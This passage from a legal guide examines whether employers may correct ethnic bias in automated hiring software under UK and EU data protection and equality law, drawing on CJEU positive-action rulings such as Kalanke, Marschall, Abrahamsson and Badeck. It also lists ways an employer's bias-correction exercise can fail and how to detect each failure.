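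British employers face a similar obstacle, since the equality monitoring condition does not cover decisions about individuals. Explicit consent is no easier to use in Britain, because Article 22B of the UK GDPR (*Rights of the data subject*) requires the decision to be based entirely on data that the applicant has explicitly agreed to have processed. Consent to the ethnicity question alone would not be enough.

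### The limits on positive action

Equality law would probably prohibit different cut-offs even if data protection law allowed them. Giving an applicant a lower cut-off because of ethnic origin is direct discrimination against the others unless it qualifies as positive action. The Court of Justice set the limits of positive action in cases about women in public employment.

The first concerned a law of the German state of Bremen that gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women made up less than half the staff in a pay bracket. Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glißmann both applied for a post as section manager in the parks department. A conciliation board found them equally qualified, so the law required the city to choose Glißmann. In *Kalanke v Bremen* (1995), the Court of Justice held that a rule guaranteeing women "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond promoting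 equal opportunities. It also found that the law, by aiming for equal representation at every level, replaced equality of opportunity with equality of result.

Two years later the Court accepted a milder rule in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997). North Rhine-Westphalia also gave priority to equally qualified women, but a saving clause let the employer choose a man for reasons specific to him, after an objective assessment of each case. Eurofound's *ECJ rules that law on priority for women in promotions* (1997) reports that such a law doesn't conflict with EU law if it meets certain conditions.

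Sweden went further than either German state. Its rule on university posts, according to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, automatically preferred candidates of the under-represented sex who were only sufficiently qualified, unless the difference in merit was so great that the appointment would not be objective. The Court rejected this in Abrahamsson. The heading of its press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice Case C-407/98* (2000), states that women may not receive automatic preference if their qualifications, objectively assessed, are not equal to the men's.

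Under these rulings, a pass mark of 66 for one group and 70 for the other is hard to defend. The software applies these marks automatically, with no assessment of anyone's circumstances, as in Kalanke. If the scores measure merit correctly, the lower mark also favours less qualified applicants, as in Abrahamsson.

The best defence of a lower pass mark is that the scores don't measure merit correctly. If the tool underrates applicants of Moroccan descent by four points on average, one who scores 66 is as good as another applicant who scores 70, and the lower pass mark only corrects an error. This is a serious argument, but it requires proof that the whole gap is an error, and an average error is weak evidence of the error in any particular applicant's score. An employer with such proof could also use it to correct the scores.

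Another possible defence is that shortlisting someone is not the same as hiring them. According to the summary on Lexploria, a legal research site, the Court in Badeck (C-158/97, March 2000) again accepted priority for equally qualified women, provided that employers assess every candidate objectively. It also accepted a guarantee that qualified women would be invited to interview, because an interview gives a candidate an opportunity and not the post. The version of the cut-off that adds 29 people to the shortlist without removing anyone is closest to this guarantee. But the guarantee in Badeck also applied to people with equal qualifications, and it had a basis in state law. The EU directives on ethnic origin and religion leave it to member states to adopt positive action, so a private employer needs national law that allows it.

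The same cases matter for fairness constraints, though less. A constraint that forces equal selection rates regardless of applicants' qualifications aims at equal results, which the Court criticised in Kalanke. That case concerned a choice between two identified people, whereas a retrained tool applies one rule to everyone. Still, a vendor is in a safer legal position if it uses the constraint only to remove the effect of criteria the employer can't justify.

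| Method | Whose ethnicity it needs | Article 22(4) | Equality law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | People in the training data | Probably no obstacle | Little risk, because one rule applies to all new applicants |
| Fairness constraint | People in the training data | Probably no obstacle, unless the tool learns to recognise ethnicity by proxy | Some risk if it forces equal rates regardless of qualifications |
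| Different cut-offs | Every new applicant | Blocked without explicit consent or a law that clearly allows it | Probably unlawful unless national law allows it as positive action |

Reweighting and constraints require the vendor to work with labelled records. Condition (d) arguably allows this if the vendor retrains a separate version on the employer's instructions, but not if the vendor uses the records to improve the product for all customers. An employer whose vendor offers just the common product can therefore only report the gap and the features that seem to cause it.

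### How the exercise goes wrong

Most failures happen after the data have arrived, and each leaves traces that the employer can look for.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Someone reuses the data, for example for a diversity report or a staff survey | The log contains calculations unrelated to selection rates, or another department has figures that can only come from the file |
| Hiring managers see the answers | A recruiter's account can open the database, or an answer appears in interview notes |
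| The employer keeps the data after the correction | The file, a backup or an analyst's copy still exists after the date in the record |
| The employer measures a bias and leaves it | Two successive reports show the same gap, and nobody changed the tool in between |

The employer can test for the first two failures. It can log in as a recruiter every few months and try to open the answers. It can also put an invented applicant in the file, with an unusual combination of answers. If that applicant turns up in a spreadsheet elsewhere, someone has copied the data. The analysts must leave the invented record out of their calculations.

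Employers usually keep data too long through neglect. For example, the analyst who should delete the file has left, or everyone is waiting for a late correction from the vendor. Automatic deletion on the agreed date prevents this, but the data are lost if the vendor delivers the correction after that date. The employer can reduce that risk by first agreeing a delivery date with the vendor and then setting a later deletion deadline.

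Leaving a measured bias uncorrected harms applicants most, but it also weakens the employer's legal position. Article 4a covers both detecting and correcting bias, so an employer that never corrects it will struggle to explain why it strictly needs another year of applicants' answers. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer's own report may be the evidence that shifts the burden of proof.

Such inaction is rarely deliberate. The analysts report the gap to a manager who can't change the software, the vendor disputes the method, and the next hiring round starts. It helps if the impact assessment states, before anyone knows the result, how large a gap requires action, who decides, and by when. The contract should oblige the vendor to investigate a reported gap and deliver a corrected version within a fixed time. If the vendor fails to do so, the employer's recruiters can read all the applications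 themselves until the tool works.
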